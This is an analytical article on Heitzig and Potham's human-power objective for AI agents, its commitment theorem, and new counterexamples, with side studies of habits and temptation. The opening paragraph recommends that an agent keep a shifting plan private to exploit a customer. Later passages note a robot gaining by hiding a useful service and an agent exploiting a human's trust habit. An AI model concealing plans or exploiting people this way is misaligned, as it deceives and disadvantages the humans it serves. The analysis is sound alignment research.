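The learner responds to the agent's past actions, not its policy, so the agent gains nothing by committing in advance. It can send the van early for 50 weeks and then late for 50, and it should keep this plan private. A customer who read the schedule would book the evening slot from week 51, and the agent would average 1 instead of 2.9.

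## A theorem about an agent that values the human's power

In most of the games so far, the agent could work out the best policy to commit to because it knew what the human wanted. Heitzig and Potham designed a robot that doesn't know this and doesn't try to guess it, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. Instead, the robot has a list of goals that a human might have, and it prefers situations in which the human could reach many of them. According to a theorem they offer, the robot should commit at the start to the policy that would be best for it without a commitment, so it wouldn't have to search for the best commitment.

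### Counting the goals that a human can reach

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which task A is done. Let C(s, g) be the human's chance of reaching goal g from state s if they pursue it, with later success counting for less. In the 2026 version, C(s, g) is 1 if s already belongs to g and 0 if the game has ended without reaching g. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ_H E[C(s′, g)]

Here γ_H is the human's discount factor and E averages over the next state s′, which depends on what both parties do. The robot makes this calculation for every goal on its list. The human's behaviour differs from goal to goal, but the robot's policy is the same for all of them, because the robot can't see which goal the human has.

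The human's power, measured in bits, is

W(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

A human who can choose any one of k goals and be certain of reaching it has X = k and a power of log₂ k. The logarithm makes power add up across independent games. For example, someone with two options in one game and four in another has eight combinations, and so 1 + 2 = 3 bits of power.

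The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1 so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives only 4 × (½)² = 1. With ζ = 1, both would give 2.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. One axiom requires power to increase when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces ζ to be above 1. They favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. With k possible outcomes, power is log₂ k if the human decides the outcome, 0 if the same outcome occurs whatever the human does, and −log₂ k if the outcome is pure chance.

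The robot receives a reward in every state, and this reward rises with X. With one human, its value is

V(s) = −X(s)^(−c) + γ_R E[V(s′)]

where c is a positive constant and γ_R is the robot's discount factor. (The 2026 version has an extra parameter for aversion to uncertainty, and takes this form when that parameter is 1.) If c = 1, the reward is −½ when X is 2, −1 when X is 1, and −2 when X is ½. The robot therefore loses more when X halves from 1 than it gains when X doubles.

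An older measure, called empowerment, is the number of bits of influence that a human's actions can have on later states, whatever the human's goals are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure rank two robot policies in opposite order. A human has four possible goals and three steps. The first policy blocks all four goals but lets the human flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any of them, which gives the human 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches and lets the human reach whichever goal they like, which gives about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first policy, but the second is far better by Heitzig and Potham's measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim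 that either measure is a safe objective on its own.

### What the human expects from the robot

To calculate C(s, g), the robot has to predict what the human will do, which depends on what the human expects the robot to do. Both versions of the model include the robot's commitments in the state. Let A(s) be the set of actions the robot has not ruled out in state s.

In the 2025 version, the human assumes the worst of these actions. Their estimate of how well action b serves goal g is

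Q(s, g, b) = min over a in A(s) of E[U(s′, g) + γ_H V_H(s′, g)]

where U is 1 if the next state belongs to g and 0 otherwise, and V_H is the human's equally cautious estimate of what comes later. With some probability the human acts out of habit. Otherwise they choose b with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how rational they are. At β = ∞ they always choose the action with the highest estimate.

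The 2026 version takes the model of human behaviour as given. For the theorem, Heitzig and Potham assume a perfectly rational human who assigns a positive probability to every action the robot has not ruled out.

These assumptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose a human needs a letter translated and has time either to try translating it alone, which works 30% of the time, or to ask the robot. The robot plans to translate the letter if asked, but has not committed to doing so.

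- In the 2025 version, the human assumes that the robot might refuse, so asking seems to have no chance of success. They try it alone and succeed 30% of the time. If the robot commits to translating on request, they ask and always succeed. The contribution of this goal to X rises from 0.3² = 0.09 to 1.
- In the 2026 version, the human asks if they think the robot is more than 30% likely to help. Someone who puts the chance at 50% asks and always succeeds, even without a commitment, so the robot gains nothing by committing. Someone who puts it at 20% behaves as in the 2025 version.

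The robot uses the human's estimates only to predict what the human will do, then calculates the human's chance of success from its actual plan. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the worst-case assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. A commitment removes actions from A(s), and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so the robot has a reason to commit even if it doesn't know the human's goal.

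In both versions, the human doesn't work out what the robot would find best, unlike the human in the trust game, who did so by backward induction. The 2026 paper says that people respond only to what the robot has already done, not to its policy, which they can't observe. Part of the gain from committing in this model therefore comes from telling the human what the robot would have done anyway.

### The two-button game

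In the two-button game from the opening section, the robot can commit by labelling the buttons. The table assumes ζ = 2 and a fully rational human, and leaves out discounting, as Heitzig and Potham do.

| What the robot does | Chance of A for a human who wants A | Chance of B for a human who wants B | X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Does A immediately | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
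| Leaves them unlabelled, plans A after one button and B after the other | ½ | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Leaves them unlabelled, plans A after either button | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the buttons are unlabelled, each has a worst case of 0, so the human presses one at random. If the robot plans to react to the button, X is then 2 × (½)² = ½, less than the 1 it gets by ignoring the human and doing A. A robot that has left the buttons unlabelled therefore does best by doing the same task whichever one the human presses.

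Heitzig and Potham point out that the human would still press at random if they averaged over the robot's possible actions instead of assuming the worst. That holds if the human considers A equally likely after either button. The 2026 assumption also allows a human who thinks, say, that button 1 has a 60% chance of leading to A and button 2 a 40% chance. This human always presses button 1 to get A and button 2 to get B. If the robot's private plan happens to match, X is 2 without any commitment.

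Labels also help less if the human makes mistakes. If the human presses the right button with probability p, then X = 2p², which is above 1 only if p is above about 71%. Below that, the agent leaves the human with more power by this measure if it does A immediately than if it offers the choice.

Mistakes also limit how many labelled buttons the robot should offer. Suppose there are k buttons, each for a different goal, and the human finds the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The number of buttons that maximizes X is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. For those values, X is 1.55 with two buttons, 2.13 with six and 1.57 with twenty.

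The results also depend on the list of goals. The 2026 version requires every state to belong to at least one goal, which keeps X from falling below 1. Suppose "neither task is done yet" also counts as a goal, adding 1 to X as long as the robot hasn't acted. Labelling the buttons then gives 3, leaving them unlabelled gives 1.5 or 2 depending on the robot's plan, and doing A immediately gives 1. Labelling is still best, but doing A immediately is now the worst option.

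All these sums describe the state right after the robot's first choice, but the robot maximises its value over the whole game. If the human's power still counts after the task is done, then with the original two goals and with c = 1 and γ_R = 0.9, labelling is worth −½ − 0.9 × 10 = −9.5. Doing A immediately is worth −10, and leaving the buttons unlabelled with the reactive plan is worth −11, so the ranking is the same as before.

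The robot's choice changes if the rewards stop once the task is done. Doing A immediately is then worth −1, while labelling is worth −½ − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.21. Labelling is worth less because it makes the game longer and every reward is negative. So a patient robot labels the buttons only if rewards based on the human's power continue after the task.

### Two versions of the theorem

The theorem is Proposition 1 in the 2025 paper and Proposition 9 in the 2026 paper. Both concern a robot that can commit at the start to any pure policy for the rest of the game.

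| | Proposition 1 (2025) | Proposition 9 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | one | one |
| The human | fully rational, apart from habits | fully rational |
| The robot | always takes the action with the highest value | the same |
| The human's beliefs | the worst action not ruled out | positive probability on each action not ruled out |
| The human's goals | do not depend on whether the robot has committed | the same |
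| The human's habits | not affected by the robot's commitments | none |
| Policy to commit to | the optimal pure policy, meaning what the robot would do after not committing | the pure policy that would maximise the robot's value in the game without commitment |
| Conclusion | committing to it immediately is optimal | committing to it is weakly optimal, and generically strictly optimal |

The condition on goals excludes, for example, a human who wants the robot to stay free to change its mind, and the condition on habits excludes a human who becomes careless once the robot has committed. Proposition 1 states the condition on goals as a condition on the robot, which must not care about making commitments for their own sake. The proof turns this into a condition on the human's goals, and the 2026 version states it that way.

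In the 2026 conclusion, "weakly optimal" means that no alternative is better, and "strictly optimal" means that every alternative is worse. "Generically" allows for exceptions, such as ties or a robot whose actions don't affect what the human should do.

The condition that the robot always takes the best action is substantial, because Heitzig and Potham don't recommend such a robot. They prefer one that maximises softly, choosing better actions more often but not always, in case the measure of power misses something important. Their robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to the size of its (negative) value raised to the power −β_R, and they used β_R = 5 in their simulations. In the two-button game, each way of labelling has value −9.5 and doing either task immediately has value −10, so such a robot labels the buttons only about half the time.

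### The proof

Both papers use essentially the same argument. Let π* be the policy that is best for the robot if it makes no commitment. The proof compares the game without a commitment to the game where the robot has committed to π*.

1. **Matching states.** Each state s in the game without a commitment has a twin f(s) in the game with one. The only difference is that in f(s) the robot has committed to π*. Because the human's goals ignore this difference, s belongs to a goal exactly when f(s) does. In the 2025 version, the human's habits are also the same in s and f(s).
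2. **Equal behaviour, equal values.** The robot follows π* in both games. If the human also behaves the same way in both, their chance of reaching any goal is the same from s as from f(s).
3. **The informed human does at least as well.** After the commitment, π* is the only policy the robot can follow, so the human's beliefs about the robot are correct. The behaviour they choose therefore gives them the best possible chance of reaching their goal against π*. They could still behave as they would have done without the commitment, so their chance can't be lower than before. (With habits, the same reasoning applies to the part of their behaviour that they choose.)
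4. **Combining the steps.** Write h for the human's behaviour without the commitment and h* for their behaviour with it. For every goal g and every state s,

   C(s, g) = chance under h from s = chance under h from f(s) ≤ chance under h* from f(s) = C(f(s), g).

5. **The robot's value follows.** Since no goal has become harder to reach, X(f(s)) is at least X(s), and so the robot's reward in f(s) is at least its reward in s. Working back from the end of the game, Heitzig and Potham conclude that committing to π* is worth at least as much to the robot as not committing.
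6. **Other commitments.** They argue "in the same fashion" that committing to π* is worth at least as much as committing to any other policy.

In the translation example, π* is "translate if asked". A human who tries alone succeeds 30% of the time in both games (step 2). An informed human can still try alone, but they know the robot will help if asked, so they ask and always succeed (step 3). The inequality in step 4 is then 0.3 ≤ 1.

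If the human would have asked anyway, both sides of the inequality equal 1 and the commitment changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham expect the inequality to be strict in the generic case, where the human's best behaviour depends on the human's beliefs about the robot.

Steps 1 to 5 are the argument for claim 1 from the opening section (committing to π* is no worse than not committing), and step 6 is the argument for claim 3 (no other commitment is better). Steps 5 and 6 need the closest checking.

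### How many times to ask for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham's next example also involves a commitment, but the theorem doesn't apply because the human makes mistakes, so the robot has to compare possible commitments directly. The human wants either A or B. The robot chooses a number k and commits to acting once the human has given the same order k times in a row (one order and k − 1 confirmations). If the answers differ, the round starts again. At each step, the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε.

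A round has three possible results:

- All k answers are right, with probability p = (1 − ε)^k, and the robot does what the human wants.
- All k answers are wrong, with probability ε^k, and the robot does the other task.
- The answers are mixed, with probability q = 1 − p − ε^k, and the human has to start again k steps later.

Heitzig and Potham assume that the robot cares only about the human's immediate power, so γ_R = 0. By symmetry, A and B have the same chance of success C, and the robot chooses the k that makes C as large as possible. The two papers give different formulas for it:

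2025: C = p/(1 − γ_H^k q)

2026: C = γ_H^k p/(1 − γ_H^k q)

For a human with γ_H = 0.99 who makes a mistake 10% of the time, the results are:

| Orders needed (k) | Chance that the robot ends up doing the wrong task | C, 2025 formula | C, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.984 | **0.964** |
| 3 | 0.14% | **0.988** | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The 2025 paper gives k = 3, meaning that the robot asks for confirmation twice, and the 2026 paper gives k = 2, meaning that it asks once. The whole difference comes from the extra factor γ_H^k in the 2026 formula, which makes it discount for every step. The 2025 formula discounts only for rounds that fail, so if the first round succeeds, its k steps are not discounted.

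Requiring a third order lowers the chance of the wrong task by about 1.1 percentage points but raises the average number of steps from 2.4 to 4.1. At a loss of roughly 1% per step, the extra steps lose about 1.7%, which is more than the third order gains. If only failed rounds count as delay, the average delay rises from 0.4 steps to 1.1, a loss of about 0.7%, so the third order seems worthwhile.

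The 2026 formula is the one that fits the definition of C. The general equations in the 2025 paper also discount later success, so if Heitzig and Potham had applied them to the first round, they would have got k = 2 there too.

The best k depends strongly on the human's patience. With a 10% error rate and the 2026 formula, asking for any confirmation is worthwhile only if γ_H is above about 0.94. For a very patient human, the best k is roughly ln(1 − γ_H)/ln ε, which gives 2 at γ_H = 0.99, 3 at 0.999 and 4 at 0.9999. As mistakes become more frequent, the best k first rises, then falls when they are so common that the human too often fails to confirm a correct order.

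According to the 2025 paper, a robot that also cares about the human's later power would ask more often, because the human keeps both options until the robot acts. The robot still has to obey eventually, since otherwise the human could get neither A nor B.

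## Habits and preferences about commitment

In the confirmation example, the robot had to allow for human mistakes. It may also face a human who acts out of habit, or one who cares whether the robot has committed in advance. The 2025 theorem assumes that the commitment itself does not affect the human's habits or preferences.

### Two conditions on the human

In their 2025 model, Heitzig and Potham describe human behaviour as a mixture:

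behaviour = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × reasoned choice

Here ν (nu) is the probability that the human acts out of habit. The habit is a default policy, such as "press button 1" or "drive on the right", and it can reflect social norms. Both ν and the default policy can vary with the situation and the human's goal.

The proof works only if the human's goals, default policy, and probability ν of following that policy do not depend on whether the robot has committed.

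Heitzig and Potham word the 2025 theorem so that the habit condition, like the goal condition, applies to the robot. Taken literally, the two conditions would exclude nothing in their model, because the robot values only human power and has no habits, since it always takes the best action.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham mention habits only in an appendix, as an example of how a robot might model people. The restated theorem has no condition on habits because it assumes a perfectly rational human. It therefore doesn't cover a human with habits, even if a commitment would leave those habits unchanged.

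### When a commitment changes a habit

Suppose the human in the two-button game guesses that button 1 leads to A and button 2 to B, and the robot privately plans exactly that. The human reaches either goal for certain, so X, the sum that measures their power, is 2 without any commitment. (If the human assumes the worst about the robot, as in the 2025 model, the guess would itself have to be a habit.)

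Now the robot formally commits to the same plan. The human relaxes and presses button 1 without thinking half the time. A human who wants A still always gets it, but one who wants B gets it only half the time:

X = 1² + (½)² = 1.25

Here, committing to the policy the robot would have followed anyway lowers the human's power. Step 3 of the proof fails because the informed human does worse than before.

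A stable habit doesn't cause this damage. If the human presses button 1 out of habit half the time, whether or not the buttons are labelled, and presses at random the rest of the time when there are no labels, then without labels they get A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼. X is then 0.625, and labelling the buttons raises it to 1.25.

Even if commitment makes a human's habit worse, this matters only if the human was doing well before. If the human guesses the right button with probability p when the robot hasn't committed, X is 2p², which exceeds 1.25 only if p is above about 79%. A robot that expects its commitment to make people careless can still calculate whether to commit, but it can't rely on the theorem for the answer.

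### Which side of the road

A habit can also determine which commitment is best. In an example from the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham put the robot on a street where people normally drive on the right. If there are many drivers, each keeps right because they expect the others to, and the robot keeps right to avoid collisions.

That reasoning doesn't apply when there is only one other driver. The human has no other people to form expectations about and, in this model, doesn't expect the robot to keep right unless it has committed to that. If the human also has no habit, they choose a side at random. The robot can prevent collisions by committing to either side, because the human will then choose the same one. If the human has a habit of driving on the right, the robot does better by committing to the right.

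Heitzig and Potham give no numbers, but their model makes it easy to add some. Suppose the human drives on the right by habit with probability ν and otherwise reasons perfectly. The chance of a collision is then:

| Habit of driving right (ν) | No commitment, robot drives right | Robot commits to right | Robot commits to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
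| 80% | 10% | 0% | 80% |

The stronger the habit, the less the robot gains by committing to the right, because the human already does what the commitment is meant to make them do. Committing to the left is worse than not committing when ν is above one third.

These results depend on the robot's estimate of ν. A robot that wrongly believes people have no such habit would see no difference between the two sides. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially in its assumptions about human behaviour.

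### Habits that carry over

Experiments show that people can pick up habits from the rules of an interaction and keep them after the rules have changed. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. They randomly assigned each session to one of two environments:

| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
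|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| One defects against a cooperator | 5 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Rounds in the first experiment | 53, in 10 games | 51, in 45 games |
| Average earnings from those rounds | 166 | 81 |

Grim trigger sustains cooperation if the chance of another round, which acts as the discount factor, is at least ¼ with the payoffs on the left and at least ⅖ with those on the right. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium only in the first environment. The earnings suggest that people learned this. They earned about 3.1 per round in the first environment, where full cooperation would bring 4, and 1.6 in the second, where constant defection would bring 1.

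Everyone then played games with anonymous partners they met only once, so selfish behaviour had no later consequences. In the first experiment, with 96 people, those from the cooperative environment were more generous, even in the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say. In the second, with 122 people, they were more willing to pay to punish someone for being selfish towards a third person. They also reported more trust in people generally.

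Peysakhovich and Rand ruled out some simpler explanations. People from the cooperative environment weren't richer, because they had started with 40 units of money instead of 150 and ended the first stage of the first experiment with slightly less on average. They also weren't just repaying earlier partners, because the effect remained in a further online experiment where the recipients in the dictator game had taken no part in the first stage.

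The effect was much weaker among people who did well on a test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer. This fits the idea that the first stage had changed people's default behaviour, which the more reflective people then overrode. Other evidence is mixed. Some experiments found that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly, and others found no effect.

The first experiment had only six sessions and the second had ten, which is few given that everyone in a session shared an environment. The one-shot games also followed immediately, so the results don't show how long such habits last. The players' partners were people rather than machines.

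The experiments also do not show that the theorem's habit condition fails. Nobody in them could make a commitment, and the two groups behaved differently because they had different histories. In Heitzig and Potham's model, history is part of the state, so a habit that depends only on what has happened so far satisfies the condition. The condition fails only if the commitment itself sets off a different habit, for instance because people have learned to stop checking whenever something comes with a guarantee.

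Habits do change what commitment is worth to an agent that is out for its own payoff. In the trust game, suppose the human trusts by habit with probability ν and otherwise works out the best response. Without a commitment, the agent keeps the proceeds and averages

3ν + 1 × (1 − ν) = 1 + 2ν

Committing to always share brings the agent 2, so it is worthwhile only if ν is below ½. The best mixed commitment brings 2.5 and is worthwhile only if ν is below ¾. Months of honest dealing could therefore give the human a habit that the agent could exploit. But the agent would probably not benefit for long, since people in the uncooperative environment seem to have learned to defect within about 50 rounds.

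### Goals that depend on the commitment itself

The theorem's other condition fails if the human cares whether the robot has committed to a policy. Suppose the list of goals in the two-button game contains A, B and "the robot stays uncommitted".

- If the robot labels the buttons, the human can reach A or B but not the third goal, so X = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.
- If the robot does A immediately, X = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

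Without the third goal, labelling the buttons gave 2 and doing A immediately gave 1, so adding that goal has cancelled the gain from committing. If the human would have guessed the labels correctly, X would be 3 without a commitment and 2 with one, so committing would do harm.

Some people might instead want the robot to be bound. If we add that goal, X is 3 with labels and still 1 if the robot does A immediately, so the robot gains even more by committing than in the original calculation.

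To avoid drawing up a list of goals by hand, Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix that every possible state could count as a goal. This automatically breaks this condition, because their model treats states with different commitments as different states, so the goals depend on whether the robot has committed.

With this list and no discounting, X in the two-button game is 7 whether or not the robot labels the buttons. The current state contributes 1. The three states that follow when the human presses button 1, presses button 2 or does nothing contribute 3, and the three states that the robot's plan leads to from those contribute another 3. The labels no longer help because "A after button 1" and "A after button 2" are now separate goals, and a human who wants one of them knows which button to press without knowing what the robot will do.

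### Flexibility and temptation

Economists have studied preferences about commitment by asking how people rank menus, meaning sets of options from which they will choose later. David Kreps, in 1979, analysed people who like to keep their options open because they don't yet know what they will want. In his theory, the value of a menu is a sum over the person's possible later tastes:

U(menu) = Σ (value of the best option on the menu for that taste)

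Suppose an agent orders lunch for a human who will want a vegetarian dish with probability 0.6 and a hamburger with probability 0.4. The dish they want is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. An agent that values the human's welfare gets an expected 0.6 if it commits in the morning to the vegetarian dish, and 1 if it commits to order whatever the human asks for at noon.

Heitzig and Potham's X has the same form when a fully rational human makes a single choice, with the human's possible goals in place of Kreps's tastes. Giving such a human another option never lowers X.

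But people sometimes prefer fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that they will crave a hamburger at noon. They value a menu A at

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how much the person values a dish when it is the only option, and v is how tempting it is. At noon they choose the dish with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers their utility by the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the chosen dish.

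Let the vegetarian dish have u = 4 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 1. The values then depend on how tempting the hamburger is:

| Temptation of the hamburger (v) | Value if only the vegetarian dish is available | Value if both are available | What the person eats if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | vegetarian dish |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | vegetarian dish |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | hamburger |

An agent that values the human's welfare gains 0, 2 or 3 by committing to refuse orders for hamburgers. In the middle row, the human eats the same meal either way, and the commitment only spares them the effort of resisting. An agent that judged its commitments by what people eat would miss this benefit.

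In Strotz's account, taking away the hamburger would help the morning self at the expense of the noon self. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, the person has the same preferences throughout and is better off without the temptation. So their theory allows an exception to the rule that someone whose aims stay the same cannot gain by giving up options.

If the temptation is overwhelming, the two theories predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't settle whose interests the agent should serve. Their predictions differ when the person can resist. Only Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts that someone would pay to remove a hamburger from the menu when they were going to turn it down anyway.

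The agent can look for such a preference by asking the human in the morning whether they want hamburgers blocked. A yes is good evidence of temptation, but a no is weaker evidence against it, since the human may already be looking forward to the hamburger.

Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. They call this Set Betweenness. It implies that only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm. If resisting a hamburger lowers a person's utility by 2 and resisting a cake lowers it by 1.5, then resisting both lowers it by 2, so an agent that blocks only the cake doesn't help.

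In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, accepted for publication in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation, including some that may matter in applications. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves had mentioned that temptations might add up. If the costs in the example add up to 3.5, blocking the cake saves 1.5.

Heitzig and Potham's robot would not block the hamburger for any of these people. With both dishes available, a human who can resist has X = 2, and removing the hamburger lowers it to 1. If the human always gives in to the craving, X is 1 either way, because they can get only the hamburger when it is available and only the vegetarian dish when it is not. The measure treats these two outcomes as equally good.

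The robot withholds an option that could destroy the human's later power. Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider a pill that would put the human into a permanent coma. For a human with 100 reachable goals and a robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the human takes it is below about one in a million per step.

### A taste for keeping promises

An agent may also have preferences about its own commitments. Software could have an objective that penalises it for breaking its word, and many people seem to dislike breaking theirs. Economists have explained this dislike in two main ways, which lead to different results in the trust game.

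The simpler explanation is that breaking a promise lowers the promiser's payoff by a fixed amount k. If the agent has promised to share, it gets 2 by sharing and 3 − k by keeping the proceeds. If k is above 1, it shares, and a human who knows this will trust it. The promise then works as well as a binding commitment to share. Being able to bind itself would add at most 0.5 to the agent's payoff, which it could get by committing to share only half the time. If k is below 1, the promise has no effect, and a binding commitment to share raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2.

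The other explanation is guilt. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that people keep promises because they dislike letting others down. The cost of breaking a promise then depends on what the other side was expecting. Let q be the probability that the human assigns to the agent keeping its promise. If they trust the agent, they expect 2q, and they get 0 if it keeps everything. With guilt of θ per unit of disappointment, the agent shares if

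2 ≥ 3 − 2θq, which means θq ≥ ½

An agent with θ = 0.6 keeps its promise only to a human who is at least 83% sure that it will. A human who is 70% sure still trusts the agent, because their expected payoff is 1.4 and they would get only 1 alone, but the agent keeps everything. With a fixed cost above 1 for breaking its promise, the agent would have shared in both cases.

Christoph Vanberg separated the two explanations in an experiment published in 2008. After people had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, who might have received a promise from someone else. People were more likely to keep their own promise than one somebody else had made to their new partner, although they believed both partners had about the same expectations. This favours the explanation that people dislike breaking their own word, whatever their partner expects.

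A designer who wants an agent to keep its promises would therefore do better to penalise every broken promise by a fixed amount than to make the penalty depend on the human's expectations. The penalty must exceed the most the agent could gain by breaking its word, which is 1 in the trust game.

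## Where the theorem's proof holds and where it fails

According to Heitzig and Potham's theorem, a robot that values a human's power should commit at the start to π*, the policy that would be best for it without a commitment. This combines claim 1 from the opening section, that committing to π* is no worse than staying uncommitted, with claim 3, that no other commitment is better. Neither claim holds in general, but one part of the proof is sound and establishes claim 1 for a robot that cares only about the human's present power.

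The counterexamples below are new calculations from Heitzig and Potham's definitions, and no referee has checked them. Points that Heitzig and Potham or other researchers have made are attributed to them. Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers ask for independent, deliberate attempts to find faults in the whole approach (red-teaming).

As before, X is the sum that measures the human's power, with ζ = 2. The robot loses 1/X in every state (c = 1) and aims to minimize its total loss.

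### Another commitment can be better

If the robot in the two-button game leaves the buttons unlabelled, it gets X = 1 by doing task A whichever button the human presses, and only ½ by responding to the button. So π* can be either "always do A" or "always do B".

Committing to "always do A" gives X = 1, while committing to A after button 1 and B after button 2 gives X = 2. Claim 3 is therefore false in the game that Heitzig and Potham use to introduce the 2025 theorem. They correctly conclude that the robot will label the buttons, but the policy on the labels differs from the one in the theorem.

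This failure would occur even without the tie between A and B. If the robot fails at task B one time in a hundred, "always do A" is the only π*, and it still gives X = 1, while the labels give 1.98. The failure also doesn't depend on whether the human's power still counts once the task is done, because the two commitments lead to games of the same length.

The error is in the last step of the proof. To compare π* with another commitment, Heitzig and Potham take the behaviour that the human would choose under the other commitment. They show that this behaviour does no better against π* than the human's best response to π*. That is true, but a robot that had made the other commitment would not be playing π*. For a human who wants B:

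| Human's behaviour | Robot's policy | Chance of getting B |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to "always A" (either button) | always A | 0 |
| Best response to the labels (button 2) | always A | 0 |
| Best response to the labels (button 2) | follows the labels | 1 |

The proof's comparison of the top two rows is correct (0 ≤ 0), but Claim 3 requires comparing the top row with the bottom one.

Heitzig and Potham repeat this step in their 2026 proof, but the two-button game is usually not a counterexample to that version. In that version, the human usually has a guess about which button leads to which task, and the robot's best uncommitted plan is to match that guess. This gives X = 2, so π* is the right policy to commit to.

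A small change to the game brings the problem back. Suppose button 2 jams one time in ten, and the human thinks the robot is about equally likely to do either task after either button. The human presses button 1 whichever task they want done, so the robot can serve only one goal, say A. Since nobody presses button 2, the robot's plan for that button doesn't affect its value, and "always do A" is one of its best uncommitted policies. Committing to it gives X = 1. Committing to A after button 1 and B after button 2 gives 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. (The 2026 version also needs a goal such as "neither task is done yet", which adds 1 to both figures.) The theorem gives the robot no reason to prefer the better of these policies.

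### An informed human may go somewhere else

Claim 1 can fail if the robot also values the human's later power. Suppose a game has ten final outcomes, each of which is a goal. The human starts by going left or right.

- On the right, the human can choose any of outcomes 1 to 9 for certain, or take a gamble that leads to outcome 10 with probability 0.1 and to outcome 1 otherwise.
- On the left, the robot decides. It can deliver outcome 10 at once, or waste a step and then deliver outcome 1.

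The robot would deliver outcome 10, because wasting a step adds another state in which the human has no choice. But a human who has heard no commitment thinks the chance that the robot will deliver it is less than 10%, so they go right even if they want outcome 10. Once the robot commits to delivering outcome 10, a human who wants it goes left and is certain to get it.

If the human is patient and the robot hardly discounts, the robot's losses are:

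| | No commitment | Robot commits to π* |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/9.01 = 0.111 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| After the human's first move | 0.111 | 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.200 |
| At the final outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1.222 | 1.300 |

The commitment helps the human, whose chance of getting outcome 10 rises from 0.1 to 1 while no other goal becomes harder to reach. But the robot loses, because one human in ten now goes left, where only one outcome is possible, so X is 1 there instead of 9.01.

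Heitzig and Potham are right that X is at least as high here in every state with the commitment as in the matching state without it. They then conclude, "by induction" in the 2026 version, that the robot's total value is also at least as high. But this value is an average over the states that the human visits, and the commitment changes which states those are. Going left is equally bad for the robot in both games, so comparing matching states doesn't reveal the loss.

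By committing, the robot gains 0.011 at the start and loses 0.089 one step later, so committing is worthwhile only if the robot's discount factor is below 0.011/0.089, or about 0.12. Heitzig and Potham used a discount factor of 0.99 in their simulations.

The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With c = 1.1, as in those simulations, the totals are 1.178 without the commitment and 1.260 with it. If the goal "no outcome yet" is added to fit the 2026 version, and a human with that goal goes right, the totals change to 1.200 and 1.227. Slightly different probabilities wouldn't reverse the order either, so the word "generic" in the theorem doesn't exclude this case.

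Claim 2, that some commitment is no worse than none, still holds in this game. If the robot committed to the wasteful option on the left, everyone would go right, and the total would again be 1.222.

Claim 2 fails if every policy the robot can commit to would attract some human. Suppose there are eleven outcomes. Going right offers the first nine for certain and a 60% chance of either of the others, outcomes 10 and 11. If the human goes left, the robot chooses whether to deliver outcome 10 or outcome 11. A human who thinks the robot is equally likely to choose either one goes right. If the robot commits to one of them, the human who wants that outcome goes left, and the robot's total loss rises from 1.206 to 1.281. The robot could avoid this by committing to toss a coin on the left, but the theorem considers only pure policies.

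These examples raise a question about the robot's objective as well as the proof. The robot counts the human's options at every step, and a human who quickly gets what they want has fewer options left. A patient robot can therefore gain by leaving the human unaware of a service that would suit them.

### The best plan and the next step

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 proof describes π* both as the policy with the highest value in the game without commitment and as what the robot would do in that game. These are the same for an agent that Bellman's equation describes. But this robot's current payoff depends on its later actions, because the human's chance of reaching a goal depends on how the robot will respond.

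The two descriptions can give different results in the two-button game. Before the human presses an unlabelled button, the robot's best plan is "always do A", because a plan to respond to the button would lower X from 1 to ½ while the human is choosing. Once the human has pressed a button, that state is in the past and A and B both lead to X = 1, so the robot no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. If it has a slight reason to do A after button 1 and B after button 2, it will do so. In that case, a robot that decides as it goes gets X = ½ while the human is choosing, whereas committing to the plan would have kept X at 1.

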